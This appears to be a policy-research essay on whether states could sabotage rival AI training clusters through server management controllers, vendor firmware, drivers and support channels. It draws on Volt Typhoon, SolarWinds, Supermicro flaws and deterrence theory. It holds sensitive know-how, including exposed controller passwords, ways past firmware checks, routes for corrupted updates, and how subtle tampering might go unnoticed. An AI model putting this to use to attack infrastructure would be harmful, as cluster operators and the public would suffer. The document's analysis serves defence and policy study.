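In all three counts, close to 24,000 devices gave out password material. This agreement makes the figure fairly reliable, even though the firms used different methods and Lava took its list from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

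A controller that gives out this material has not necessarily been broken into, because an attacker still has to guess the password. Lava judged about a third of the values it collected to be guessable from public word lists or known factory formats. BTW Media (2026) points out that Lava had measured the spread of a flaw published in 2013, not a new one. One exposed HPE controller displayed a demand for 0.3 bitcoin, so somebody had evidently changed its login page, but nobody has confirmed that they encrypted the server's data.

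Moore's team also used AI models to help look for new flaws in 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, and confirmed 123 findings across 31 vendors. It rated 23 of these critical or high and drafted 35 advisories covering only eight vendors. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected product lines, including those of Dell, HPE, Supermicro and AMI.

Most of the 123 findings require a valid login. Moore reports four ways to gain full control of a controller without a login, on three vendors' software. Even with that control, the team found it hard to alter the controller's firmware, and harder still to run code on the server itself. These results came from emulated firmware and nine physical servers. They show what a skilled attacker could do on the models tested, but not that anyone has done it.

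Any sensible operator would keep an AI cluster's controllers off the public internet, so figures for private networks are more relevant to clusters. In Moore's sample of 130,448 management devices inside company networks, about 85 per cent of those that answered IPMI requests gave out password material, compared with 46 per cent on the internet. Moore estimated that an attacker could take control of 29 per cent of the internal devices without a login by combining old and new flaws. An attacker would first have to get into the internal network, and a well-run AI company may protect its controllers better than the companies in the sample did.

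### Controllers on AI servers

Some of Lava's findings concern companies that rent out GPUs, the accelerator chips used for AI. Lava tested two neighbouring addresses at an American provider whose published policy allowed such tests. Both servers had current Supermicro motherboards, and their controllers still had the factory passwords. Lava recovered the passwords, stopped there and told the provider the same day. The provider then closed the exposure.

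Supermicro gives each server a different factory password of ten capital letters. That allows about 141 trillion combinations, but Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. Supermicro accepted that this was plausible, repeated its advice to change the password during installation, and said it would consider longer factory passwords for future models. The Hacker News reports that Lava also found HPE servers exposed at GPU providers.

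Two servers at one provider are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and they aren't evidence about the companies that train the largest models on their own clusters. But the example is relevant to smaller AI developers that rent machines. Lava warned that one exposed controller could put at risk several customers who share a provider's infrastructure.

Nvidia, whose accelerators are in many AI clusters, reports that its security team found 18 flaws in controller firmware used in data centres and developed nine working exploits to assess the danger. The work also let the company check whether its own products were affected. In his later talk, Moore listed Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, among the products his team had tested for ways to move from one level of control to the next.

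Moore expects OpenBMC, free controller software that anyone can adapt, to become the common basis for new controllers. He names Supermicro, Dell, Nvidia and the largest cloud companies among its users. runZero's *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's login process on 15 September. Because the code is public, customers can inspect and rebuild it, which they cannot do with HPE's or AMI's code. But a flaw in shared code may affect several manufacturers, and operators still have to install the fix on each server.

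### The Supermicro dispute

Flaws in Supermicro's firmware checks are more relevant to the question of a captured update channel. A controller is supposed to reject firmware that Supermicro did not approve, but two flaws disclosed in 2025, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, allowed altered firmware to pass the check, according to *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*. The first existed because Supermicro had not completely fixed an earlier flaw that Nvidia had reported.

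The same article says that an attacker who broke into the server that distributes Supermicro's updates could have replaced the genuine files with malicious ones, and that customers' controllers would have accepted them. The attacker would not have needed to steal a signing key or, like the SolarWinds attackers, enter the build system. The article reports no case of anyone carrying out this attack.

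Claims that China has already tampered with Supermicro's products are much less certain. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards during manufacture. It said the chips were connected to the BMC and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware on the boards they tested.

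Bloomberg published further allegations in 2021, including that someone had hidden code in the boot firmware of Supermicro servers at the Pentagon. Supermicro rejected these too. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips or a sample of the code, whereas Amnpardaz published fingerprints of iLOBleed and a tool to detect it. Without similar evidence, the Bloomberg reports cannot count as a precedent for a state attacking customers through a server maker.

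## Telling espionage access from preparation for sabotage

If anyone had made available the code that Bloomberg reported was in Supermicro's firmware, investigators could have worked out what it did. It would have been harder to tell whether the people behind it were spying on the Pentagon or preparing to disable its servers.

Espionage access is system access used to collect information. Prepositioning means gaining and keeping access in order to cause damage later. Sabotage is deliberate damage to a system or disruption of its work. A victim can usually recognise sabotage by its effects, but espionage access and prepositioning may look identical because they differ only in the holder's intent.

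### What damage needs beyond access

Most of the state-backed attacks described so far were for spying, so they are evidence about sabotage only if a spy's implant could also be used for sabotage.

Access used for espionage could often have been used for sabotage too. The M.E.Doc backdoor collected information for weeks and then delivered NotPetya. The SolarWinds attackers' code could fetch further programs, which were spying tools but could have been wipers. Implants that do only one job are an exception. For example, the program that collected browser histories from 3CX's customers could not have erased anything.

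Spies and saboteurs both need access, enough privilege, a way to stay hidden and some knowledge of the network. How much more a saboteur needs depends on the kind of damage. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan explains that significant, targeted damage takes long preparation. The attacker usually has to break in early to study the target, and sometimes tests the code on a replica. The resulting attack is hard to reuse against another target. Stuxnet, for example, had a customised payload and many checks that it had reached the right machines. The attacker also needs a trigger, such as an outside order or a date written into the code.

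Simply erasing data takes much less preparation. Buchanan points out that the wiping attacks on the oil company Aramco, Sony and the casino operator Sands required no more access than a defensive intrusion would. The attackers behind NotPetya did not need to understand their victims' businesses, and the Stryker attackers reportedly used the erase command in the company's own management tool.

Preparing for precise sabotage may leave evidence, such as the theft of engineering documents, while preparing to erase data may leave only traces that a spy would also leave. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, quietly degrading a rival's training run would take precise sabotage, but wiping the cluster's servers would not.

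### SolarWinds and M.E.Doc

Analysts try to infer an intruder's purpose from the victim's intelligence value, what the intruder took, whether the intruder studied control systems, and what the same group has done before. The table applies these signs to the SolarWinds compromise and to the M.E.Doc compromise as it stood before NotPetya.

| Sign | SolarWinds Orion | M.E.Doc before 27 June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
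| Victims' value to a spy | High for the few networks entered, which included US agencies and FireEye | Low for most of the companies |
| What the attackers took | Information | Company codes and email passwords |
| Study of control systems | None reported | None reported |
| The group's record | Russia's foreign intelligence service, which exists to collect secrets | Attacks on Ukrainian organisations in December 2016, with a ransom demand that may have been a pretence |

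For SolarWinds, all four signs suggest spying. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, classed the operation as apparent espionage and recommended responding with greater resilience. It classed Russian disinformation during US elections as covert action, for which a signal to Russia might be a better response.

Some American politicians called the SolarWinds attack close to an act of war. They were right that the danger went beyond lost secrets, because the attackers' access to government networks would have let them delete files as well as copy them. But the attackers' conduct is better evidence of what they wanted than their access is. They damaged nothing, ignored most of the networks their code had reached, and took the code out of Orion in June 2020, before anyone had recognised it. A state planning widespread disruption would have had good reason to leave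 it there. Their restraint does not rule out that Russia would have used the same access to cause damage in a war.

The signs would have been a poor guide in the case of M.E.Doc. Nobody found the backdoor before NotPetya, but an analyst who had found it in April 2017 might well have concluded that spies were using it to pick out companies of interest among thousands of taxpayers. The best clue was the responsible group's record of attacking Ukrainian organisations, but an analyst would have had to identify the group first.

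Evidence that an intruder studied control systems is good reason to suspect preparation for sabotage, but a lack of such evidence does little to rule it out.

### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented case of suspected prepositioning is Volt Typhoon, a group that the United States and its allies say is sponsored by the Chinese state. Microsoft and the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exposed it on 24 May 2023. The group had been active since mid-2021 and had broken into communications, transport, utility and other organisations in Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific, and elsewhere in the United States.

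Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that Volt Typhoon was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, according to Industrial Cyber's *China-backed Volt Typhoon group strikes US critical infrastructure using ‘living-off-the-land’ techniques*. By contrast, The CyberWire's *China's Volt Typhoon snoops into US infrastructure, with special attention to Guam* (2023) reported a major cyberespionage operation.

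China denied responsibility and called the accusation disinformation. Chinese state agencies later claimed that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang, which is hard to reconcile with intruders who stayed in networks for years without a reported ransom demand.

In February 2024, the US agencies went further than Microsoft had. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), CISA, the NSA, the FBI and several partners expressed "high confidence" that the group was prepositioning itself to disrupt operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies based this on their own investigations at victim organizations.

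Part of their evidence was the choice of victims. Some were small organisations that provided essential services to larger ones or to important places. A water utility, for example, has little information that a foreign government would ordinarily want.

The group's behaviour also looked unlike ordinary spying. After obtaining administrators' passwords, the intruders did very little except look around. They returned to the same organisations over several years to check and renew their access. At one victim, they probably copied the database of user accounts from three servers in a four-year period. CISA had recently seen signs that they had kept a foothold in some networks for at least five years.

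The intruders also showed an interest in control systems. In one case they collected diagrams and documents about electrical switchgear and other control equipment. At a water utility they moved through the network for nine months and reached a server next to the control systems. Connection settings saved there might have given them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. In another compromise they entered one control system and could have reached a second.

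Taken together, the evidence is hard to explain as ordinary spying, mainly because of the water utilities, though each piece could fit espionage on its own. A patient spy renews stolen passwords, communications in Guam are worth listening to, and armed forces collect plans of a rival's infrastructure to choose targets for missiles as well as for hackers. But CISA agreed with industry reports that the group generally did not take data out of its victims' networks. The exception it described in detail involved documents about control equipment, which supports the agency's conclusion.

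CISA described no destructive payload. Volt Typhoon rarely used malware after getting in, relying instead on real accounts and the victims' own administration tools, so the owner of a compromised network might have no implant to find. The evidence supports the claim that China wanted the ability to disrupt these services, but it does not show that China had decided to use it.

### What researchers have learned since

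In December 2023, a takedown disrupted the KV botnet, a network of hijacked routers through which Volt Typhoon hid its traffic. The group had already begun building a replacement, which Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecoms company Lumen, named Silent Train and described on 28 October 2026. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, reports that the intruders routed each operation along a new path through as many as six hijacked devices and other relays.

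Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that Lumen's monitoring led to hundreds of warnings to victims over three years, but that a typical session through the relay network targeted only one to five organisations. The group used previously unknown flaws to break into systems that manage many devices or a whole network. One was N-able's N-central, which contractors use to look after their clients' computers. The researchers noted that breaking into such a system gave the group in one step what it would otherwise have had to get by moving noisily from machine to machine.

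This is the closest link between suspected prepositioning and remote-management tools. The group broke into customers' copies of the products, much as the Kaseya attackers did. Help Net Security does not report that the group compromised any vendor's update channel.

The new evidence about purpose is less clear than the 2024 evidence. Black Lotus Labs found that the group most often targeted Hawaii, California and Texas, which have military bases and communications links that matter in the Indo-Pacific, and considered this consistent with prepositioning. California and Texas are also the two most populous states, so they would rank high on almost any list of victims. Hawaii's high ranking is stronger evidence of purpose because the state has only about 1.4 million people. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources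 who say that the operation also affected utilities and Energy Department facilities.

Other findings fit spying better than sabotage. The victims included defence contractors and universities with military links. Cisco's researchers described a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train, and which stole the keys that protect traffic on victims' networks, which are useful for reading messages. McLaughlin reports that US officials consider Volt Typhoon's targets valuable both for intelligence and for causing physical damage, such as cutting off power or access to ports.

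The kind of victim is also not enough to tell espionage from preparation for sabotage. In August 2026, US authorities seized internet domains belonging to another Chinese state-sponsored group, QTFY. It had targeted utilities, telecoms companies and hospitals and broken into three Energy Department laboratories. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* describes its work as espionage, although many of its targets were in the same sectors as Volt Typhoon's.

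In *Major Cyber Incident*, Bamber and Shelley (September 2026) described Volt Typhoon as a long-running espionage campaign that had been assessed as preparation to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan. Both descriptions can be true if the group collects information partly to plan the disruption.

### Buchanan's dilemma

Buchanan's book applies the security dilemma, an idea from international relations, to hacking. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to others, whose responses then make the first state less safe. A state that wants the option of a precise cyberattack has to break into the target long before it decides whether to attack. The victim may then mistake a contingency plan for an imminent attack.

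States also break into each other's networks to defend their own. Buchanan cites leaked documents that describe how the NSA entered five computers that Chinese hackers worked from. The agency learned whom they planned to target next and obtained their new tools, which helped it protect American networks. If the Chinese operators had discovered the intrusion, they would have had little reason to believe it was defensive.

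Even a government that correctly recognises an intrusion as defensive can't be sure it will stay defensive, because intentions can change overnight, as a review from West Point's Modern War Institute notes. The victim therefore assumes the worst and may launch intrusions of its own. Defense One (2017) applied this reasoning to American implants in Russian networks, which Russia would see as offensive and might answer with "defensive" measures that threatened the United States.

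Spies can also cause damage by accident. *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* (Buchanan, 2017) mentions reports that a failed NSA spying operation cut Syria off from the internet in 2012. If a spy's faulty code crashed a training run, the cluster's owner might reasonably mistake the crash for sabotage.

According to *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, Buchanan argues that evenly matched states still face the cybersecurity dilemma. He is answering the objection that a few states have far greater hacking abilities than the rest, so a weak state that finds one intrusion learns little about the danger it already faced. His answer is convincing for the United States and China, the likeliest rivals in AI.

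The historical record is a stronger objection. The United States found Russian intruders in its own agencies in 2020 and Chinese intruders in its utilities from 2023. Its known responses, which included publicly attributing the intrusions, advising defenders and disrupting the hackers' infrastructure, did not come close to war. But nobody outside government knows what it did in secret, and it was not fighting either country at the time. Buchanan's argument is most worrying in a crisis, when a government has less time to investigate and more reason to expect an attack.

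### Rovner's intelligence contest

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who spent a year at the NSA and US Cyber Command, thinks theories of war are the wrong guide to most hacking between states. His *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019) describes this hacking as mainly a struggle to steal, protect and corrupt information. States also use it to undermine each other's morale and alliances, sabotage each other's capabilities, and place assets where they could collect intelligence during a war. Spy services did all this before computers, and no threat will persuade a rival to stop collecting secrets.

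On this view, a victim does not have to treat every implant as the start of an attack. Rovner finds that victims have been surprisingly tolerant, and suggests that states may accept each other's covert campaigns as a safer substitute for war. The war in Ukraine gives this argument some support. RUSI's *On the Promises and Consequences of the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* notes that cyber operations have added to the friction of that war but have not been its decisive or primary tool.

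In 2017, Rovner argued that officials need not fear extensive and lasting collateral damage from offensive hacking. Buchanan replied that governments hide much of what they do, so public data cannot show whether one hidden operation provoked another. He also thought Stuxnet was a poor model because its developers took unusual care to limit the damage.

Others doubt that old ideas about spying fit hacking on today's scale. In *Policy Roundtable*, Chesney, Smeets and colleagues summarise the disagreement among six scholars. Michael Warner, a US Cyber Command historian, thinks the scale of hacking has changed its nature. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett agree, and trace constant competition to the way computer networks connect everyone. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, cites related work arguing that states can achieve strategic results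 through hacking without going to war.

Rovner's theory also gives a victim little help in working out what an implant is for. He uses "prepositioning" mainly for assets that would collect intelligence in wartime, whereas CISA uses it for access meant to cause disruption. He allows that such assets also help a state prepare for various contingencies and might give it some leverage. Volt Typhoon therefore fits his theory, but so would a group that only wanted to read email, because the theory covers spying, sabotage and preparation for either.

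### An implant in a rival's cluster

Suppose an AI company finds an unknown program in the management network of its largest cluster, the network through which administrators reach the servers' controllers. The program has stolen administrators' passwords and listed the servers, but it contains no code for damaging anything.

The company can conclude very little from the absence of a payload. An intruder with those passwords could do damage through the controllers' ordinary functions. Only a subtler plan, such as spoiling a training run unnoticed, would need special code, and a careful attacker would deliver it late to avoid discovery.

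Finding no payload is only weak evidence that an intrusion is espionage, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that of 100 such intrusions, 70 are by spies and 30 are by states preparing sabotage. No spy leaves a payload, and 24 of the 30 saboteurs haven't delivered theirs yet. Of the 94 intrusions without a payload, 24 are preparation for sabotage, so finding no payload lowers the probability of sabotage only from 30 per cent to about 26 per cent.

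An intruder's location is also ambiguous evidence of intent. A management network contains hardly any research, so an intrusion there suggests sabotage, but a spy could pass through it to reach the trained model. A rival government might also only want to know how many chips are running, to judge how close the work is to completion and whether it needs to stop the project.

The company would learn more by checking whether the intruder had studied how it restores servers after a failure. A saboteur who wants a long outage has much more reason to do this than a spy does. If 60 per cent of the saboteurs in the illustration and 10 per cent of the spies had done so, about 14 saboteurs and 7 spies would fit the evidence, and the chance of sabotage would rise to about two in three.

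The company's engineers would do much the same clean-up whether the intruders were spying or preparing for sabotage. The difference matters more to their government, which must decide whether to protest, retaliate or ignore the intrusion as routine spying.

### Whether a secret access can deter

A threat can deter only a rival that knows about it, but a state that reveals its hidden access soon loses that access. Buchanan illustrates the first point with a joke from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet told anyone. For the second, he quotes Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber security coordinator, who said that cyber capabilities are easy to defend against once the other side knows much about them.

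Rovner describes a partial solution, which he calls clandestine signalling. A state can hint at secret offensive abilities to make a rival doubt its defences. It could also reveal one point of access and let the rival wonder how many others it has. This works only if the rival believes in implants it cannot find, and hints are easy to fake.

Volt Typhoon may have produced a similar effect without any announcement. US agencies know that the group has entered many utilities, but not all of them, and closing its access to one does not end the threat to the others. The effect depends on there being many poorly defended targets. A country may have only a few clusters able to train the most advanced models, and their owners could search every one after a warning, though they could still miss something.

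Rovner doubts that hidden threats change much, because there is little evidence that threats without physical force alter behaviour. He makes an exception for deterring major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such attacks take a lot of time, money and organisation and would invite a ferocious response, so the victim's threat to retaliate is believable. If a government regarded its AI clusters as critical infrastructure, this exception would work against the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, because the threat of retaliation might deter the would-be saboteur.

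Measures that ease the security dilemma would also weaken a threat of sabotage. Buchanan suggests that a state could show good faith by disclosing software flaws it has discovered so that vendors can fix them, but it could then no longer use those flaws to enter a rival's cluster.

A deterrent threat also needs a demand. In the thought experiment, the cluster's owner has found a program with no name or message attached, and does not know which project the intruder wants stopped, if any. A government that sent its demand privately would have to admit the intrusion.

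## Drivers, firmware and support channels in AI clusters

The program in that thought experiment was already inside the cluster's management network. For it to have arrived through a vendor's channel, someone at the AI company would normally have had to download and install the vendor's file. Nvidia mostly leaves these steps to its data-centre customers. A state that corrupted an Nvidia release would therefore depend far more on the operator's habits than the ASUS attackers did, because their victims' computers fetched updates automatically.

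### How code gets into a cluster

According to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*, operators of the DGX H100/H200, a server with eight accelerators, download firmware from a support portal and install it through the server's management controller or its operating system. One package covers the motherboard and the controller, and another covers the accelerators and the switches that link them. The motherboard package can also include firmware for drives from Samsung, Kioxia and Micron, so a compromise at one of those companies might reach a cluster inside an Nvidia download. Network cards have a separate update tool.

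The server rejects unsigned firmware, according to Nvidia's *Security*, a page of the same manuals. Recent accelerators also have their own hardware root of trust, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The certificates in Nvidia's security chips all lead back to Nvidia's own root certificate, and Nvidia supports no other provider's. These checks would stop most outsiders, but not an intruder who could sign files as Nvidia.

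Operators download drivers from a public page or a licensing portal. In May 2026 Nvidia fixed 14 driver flaws, the worst of which could let an attacker run code or crash the machine, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. ASCII.jp's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを* lists fixed versions for several branches of the data-centre driver, so an operator can stay on an older branch and still get security fixes. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that on 30 September Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU software, 98 of them in the driver. The flaws were programming mistakes, not signs of tampering, but they make it risky to stop updating a cluster's software.

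Nvidia's GPU Operator, which sets up drivers across a cluster, by default downloads container images from the internet, each packaging a program with the libraries it needs. A cluster's administrators can instead keep a private registry (a store of containers) and a mirror (a copy of the package collection) inside the data centre. AMD's *Air-gapped Installation Guide* describes the same arrangement for its own accelerators.

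Nvidia also sells cluster-management software called Mission Control, and says most sites running it are air-gapped, meaning they have no internet connection. Staff download everything on a connected machine, take it to the site and use checksums to confirm that the copy is complete. Nvidia suggests moving one component by USB stick or secure file transfer and comparing it with a checksum from its support staff. Comparing checksums would not reveal that attackers had altered a file at the vendor, because the vendor's checksum would match the altered file. According to Nvidia, some highly restricted sites also require a security team to review network software on a portable disk before anyone installs it.

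Signatures do not cover all the risks from vendor support and replacement parts. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article, tells customers to turn off Secure Boot if an update to an accelerator's security chip has failed. The advice is legitimate, but it shows that a support page can lead an operator to lower a defence. Vendor engineers may also work closely with operators. A talk summary from the @Scale engineering conference says that Nvidia's teams helped Meta build health checks for its accelerators, though it does not say whether they had access to Meta's clusters. Replacement parts arrive with firmware already installed. According to Nvidia, the recovery copy on one of its network devices usually dates from manufacture, so the safety of restoring the device usually depends on how secure the factory was.

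The table uses Nvidia's servers as its main example, and other makers' arrangements may differ.

| Route | Who vouches for the code | How it arrives | How operators can copy, test or stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator drivers | Nvidia, and on some Linux servers the distributor or the operator | The operator or a cluster tool downloads them | Private mirror, or an older branch that still gets fixes |
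| Server and accelerator firmware | Nvidia signs it | The operator downloads it | Small groups of servers at a time |
| Containers | The vendor that publishes them | A cluster tool downloads them by default | Private registry |
| Network cards and switches | Nvidia, or Intel for some cards | The operator downloads the firmware | Staged updates, and a security review at some sites |
| Cluster-management software | Nvidia, with checksums | The operator downloads it | Copy of the server image, updated in stages |
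| Management controllers | Nvidia or the server's maker | The operator downloads the firmware | Separate network behind a firewall |
| Vendor engineers and support pages | No signature covers their advice | At the operator's request | The operator decides whether to follow it |
| Replacement parts | The part's maker | Already installed on delivery | Check and update before the server returns to work |

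By default, only the container tools download code without somebody choosing each file, and an operator can redirect them to a private copy.

### Reach depends on the operator

An attacker could use the same code throughout a cluster of identical servers, but large fleets are often less uniform. Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, warn that cloud companies advertise uniform capacity while engineers running more than 10,000 GPUs have to deal with differences in the hardware. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta now trains models on both Nvidia and AMD accelerators. A corrupted Nvidia driver would not run on the AMD machines.

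Operators also stagger updates. Meta (2024) describes "maintenance trains", which take a small group of servers out of service, install all the waiting updates and move on to the next group. The train stops automatically if too many servers fail, and new versions go through test phases before they reach the whole fleet. HPE's *Managed Rollout*, a guide for supercomputer operators, describes a rollout that starts with a single test server. In a cluster of 12,500 servers updated in groups of 2 per cent, an update that broke machines immediately would disable about 250 servers before the rollout stopped.

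This limits crude damage, but a corrupted update that did no visible harm would still reach every server eventually, because Meta guarantees that the train visits them all within a fixed time. A test on a few servers may also miss faults that appear only in large jobs. Engineers training a language model on the Swiss supercomputer Alps found that a defect in an Nvidia library made large jobs almost certain to fail at start-up (*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026)).

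Meta's practice may be better than average. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, found that governments and industry mostly treat AI data centres like any others, with no separate security requirements. Mission Control's air-gapped sites are also not a representative sample, because large AI companies may use their own management software.

### Concealment from engineers who measure everything

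Engineers watch a training run closely because one slow server can hold up thousands of others, so they would soon notice an update that stopped machines from working. At Alps, they traced the failed jobs to a particular Nvidia library. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that engineers traced a growing number of drive failures during a 32,000-GPU training run to a firmware bug. Both faults were accidental and came from suppliers' code.

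Subtler damage could be mistaken for ordinary breakdowns. The 32,000-GPU run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate a cluster of 12,500 servers would have about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes, and a few more might attract little attention. *Mycroft* (2025) reports that some faults halt training without an obvious alert, so the accelerators may sit idle until somebody notices. But damage within the normal range achieves little. The 32,000-GPU run still spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on effective training, so doubling the failures would probably take up only another 3 to 5 per cent of that time.

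Sabotage could also corrupt calculations without stopping them. Faulty chips already do this by accident, which engineers call silent data corruption. The team behind the 32,000-GPU run looked for it by repeating a short training run on one server with the same data. A healthy server should produce the same result every time, so a difference reveals a fault. This check is less useful against tampered software, which could make every server produce the same wrong answer each time.

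Comparing training results across different makers' hardware is a better check. Meta trained tens of models on both Nvidia and AMD machines and found that the training loss, a measure of the model's errors, differed by no more than 0.3 per cent. Corrupted software from one company would have to leave the results almost unchanged to pass this check. Few operators can afford two large fleets, but smaller test runs on a second maker's hardware would give some protection.

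The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to prevent the development of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers would probably notice interference long before training ended, because they track a model's performance carefully. This is convincing for damage large enough to ruin a model, but less certain for a small loss of quality, since developers cannot know exactly how good the model would have been without interference.

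### Containment when everyone uses the same product

Nvidia's May bulletin covered products for gamers, designers and data centres. The patched Linux drivers for workstations and data centres have the same version numbers, so a corrupted driver release could probably reach both. It could also reach the attacker's own clusters and those of its allies, including any Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres if China were the attacker. Firmware is a narrower channel, because a package for one model of server is useful only to owners of that model. But those owners may be in many countries, and any of them could discover the tampering.

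The attacker would have to pick out the intended targets from among the victims. Because an air gap rules out doing this from a server, as the SolarWinds attackers did, the code would have to recognise the target by itself, as ShadowHammer's did.

An air gap would also prevent the attacker from cancelling a timed attack if the rival conceded. A state that threatens sabotage must be able to call it off, so this kind of access would be a poor deterrent even if the attack would succeed.

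An intruder in the operator's private registry could avoid most collateral damage, because the registry serves only the operator's machines. Private copies protect a cluster from a vendor's bad release but give the operator another system to guard. Breaking into the registry would resemble the Stryker attack more than a vendor compromise, because the attacker would have to get into the AI company itself.

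### Persistence: how long repair would take

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If, purely for illustration, each server needs half an hour of hands-on repair, the work takes 6,250 hours. That is about two and a half days with 100 technicians on duty around the clock, or about eight working days if 100 technicians each work eight hours a day.

Updating a server's firmware may take more than half an hour. Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* allows about 90 minutes for the motherboard and accelerators, five or six minutes without power, and then about 30 minutes for the network cards. Most of that time is spent waiting, so staff can update several servers at once over the network and, with suitable power equipment, cut their power remotely. But if the operator no longer trusted the management controllers, technicians might have to attend each machine.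 At two hours per server, 100 technicians would need 250 hours each to update 12,500 servers, or more than ten days of round-the-clock work.

A spare copy of the firmware could shorten the repair. Nvidia's *eRoT Measurements* describes two firmware slots for each component, with updates overwriting the slot not in use. A later step in Nvidia's procedure copies the new version to the other slot, so a corrupted release could end up in both. Operators start that step themselves for the controller and the boot firmware, so they could wait until they trust the new version.

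If the damage were permanent, the supply of parts would matter more than labour. If the operator had 250 spare boards and its supplier could deliver 500 a week, replacing all 12,500 boards would take about 24 and a half weeks, though half the cluster could be working after twelve. If the attack had destroyed boards in only 5 per cent of the servers, the spares and one week's delivery would be enough. The spares and delivery figures are invented, and a manufacturer might divert boards from other customers to an important one. With these figures, a saboteur who wanted months of delay would have to destroy hardware across most of the cluster.

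If a company saves a copy of its model, called a checkpoint, to separate storage every three hours, a sudden attack will set training back by at most three hours plus the time for repairs. A 62-hour outage would lengthen a 90-day run by about 3 per cent. The company could also continue from the checkpoint on another cluster, if it had one free.

Checkpoints help less if tampering goes unnoticed, because every copy saved after it began may contain the damage. A company that discovered in week ten that its calculations had been wrong since week six would have to return to the last good checkpoint and repeat four weeks of work. Quiet tampering could set the company back further than a crude attack that was quickly repaired, but engineers already look for wrong results and might catch it.

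These estimates leave out the investigation. After a wipe, the operator would have to find the attacker's way in and close it before restarting the cluster, or the attacker could repeat the attack. The operator's engineers could compare fingerprints of the firmware on each server with Nvidia's reference values. This would detect firmware altered on the server, but not malicious code that Nvidia had unknowingly signed and listed as genuine.

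### Intent: a cluster worth robbing

A trained model is stored as a set of numbers called weights, and whoever copies them has the model. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the policy analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that this could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A state that can copy its rival's models has a reason not to wreck the cluster that produces them. Unless other evidence suggests sabotage, an implant in a connected cluster is therefore more likely to be there for theft.

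An implant in an air-gapped cluster would be better evidence that the attacker was preparing to cause damage, because a spy would have trouble getting data out. It still wouldn't be conclusive, since the implant might have arrived in a vendor's release meant for other customers, or a spy might have an employee who could carry data out.

### The dispute over deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to restrain one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. MIRI tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence:

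1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line, the act that triggers a response.
2. The threatening state can monitor that line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes it has the means to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes it has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

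MIRI considers the lack of a clear red line that states can monitor to be the main weakness, but it also doubts how well sabotage would work. It argues that interfering with a training run would at most make developers lose some progress, because they could return to an earlier checkpoint. On destroying hardware, it notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI hardware varies and belongs to different operators, who could detect an attack and stop it before it reached most of the machines, if necessary by turning off the power. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged and slowed each other's projects but never halted them, though MIRI admits the sample is limited.

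Stuxnet shows little about how much damage a management tool could do, because its makers wanted it to stay hidden. The attack on Viasat disabled tens of thousands of devices within hours, and the attack on Stryker reportedly did the same. MIRI's point about recovery is stronger, because Viasat's customers had to wait for new modems, while an AI developer with intact checkpoints and boards could resume work within days or weeks.

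MIRI concludes that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it, and that a state believing it could win lasting dominance would accept the delay. A rival could deter such a state only by threatening things other than its AI projects, which could lead to a wider war. MIRI would prefer red lines that apply much earlier, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres.

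Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop AI development, since a company could move its training elsewhere. They add that the threat of retaliation might deter the saboteur, citing the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They suggest the United States could reject the scheme by making its AI projects harder to attack and promising massive retaliation, though they call this risky.

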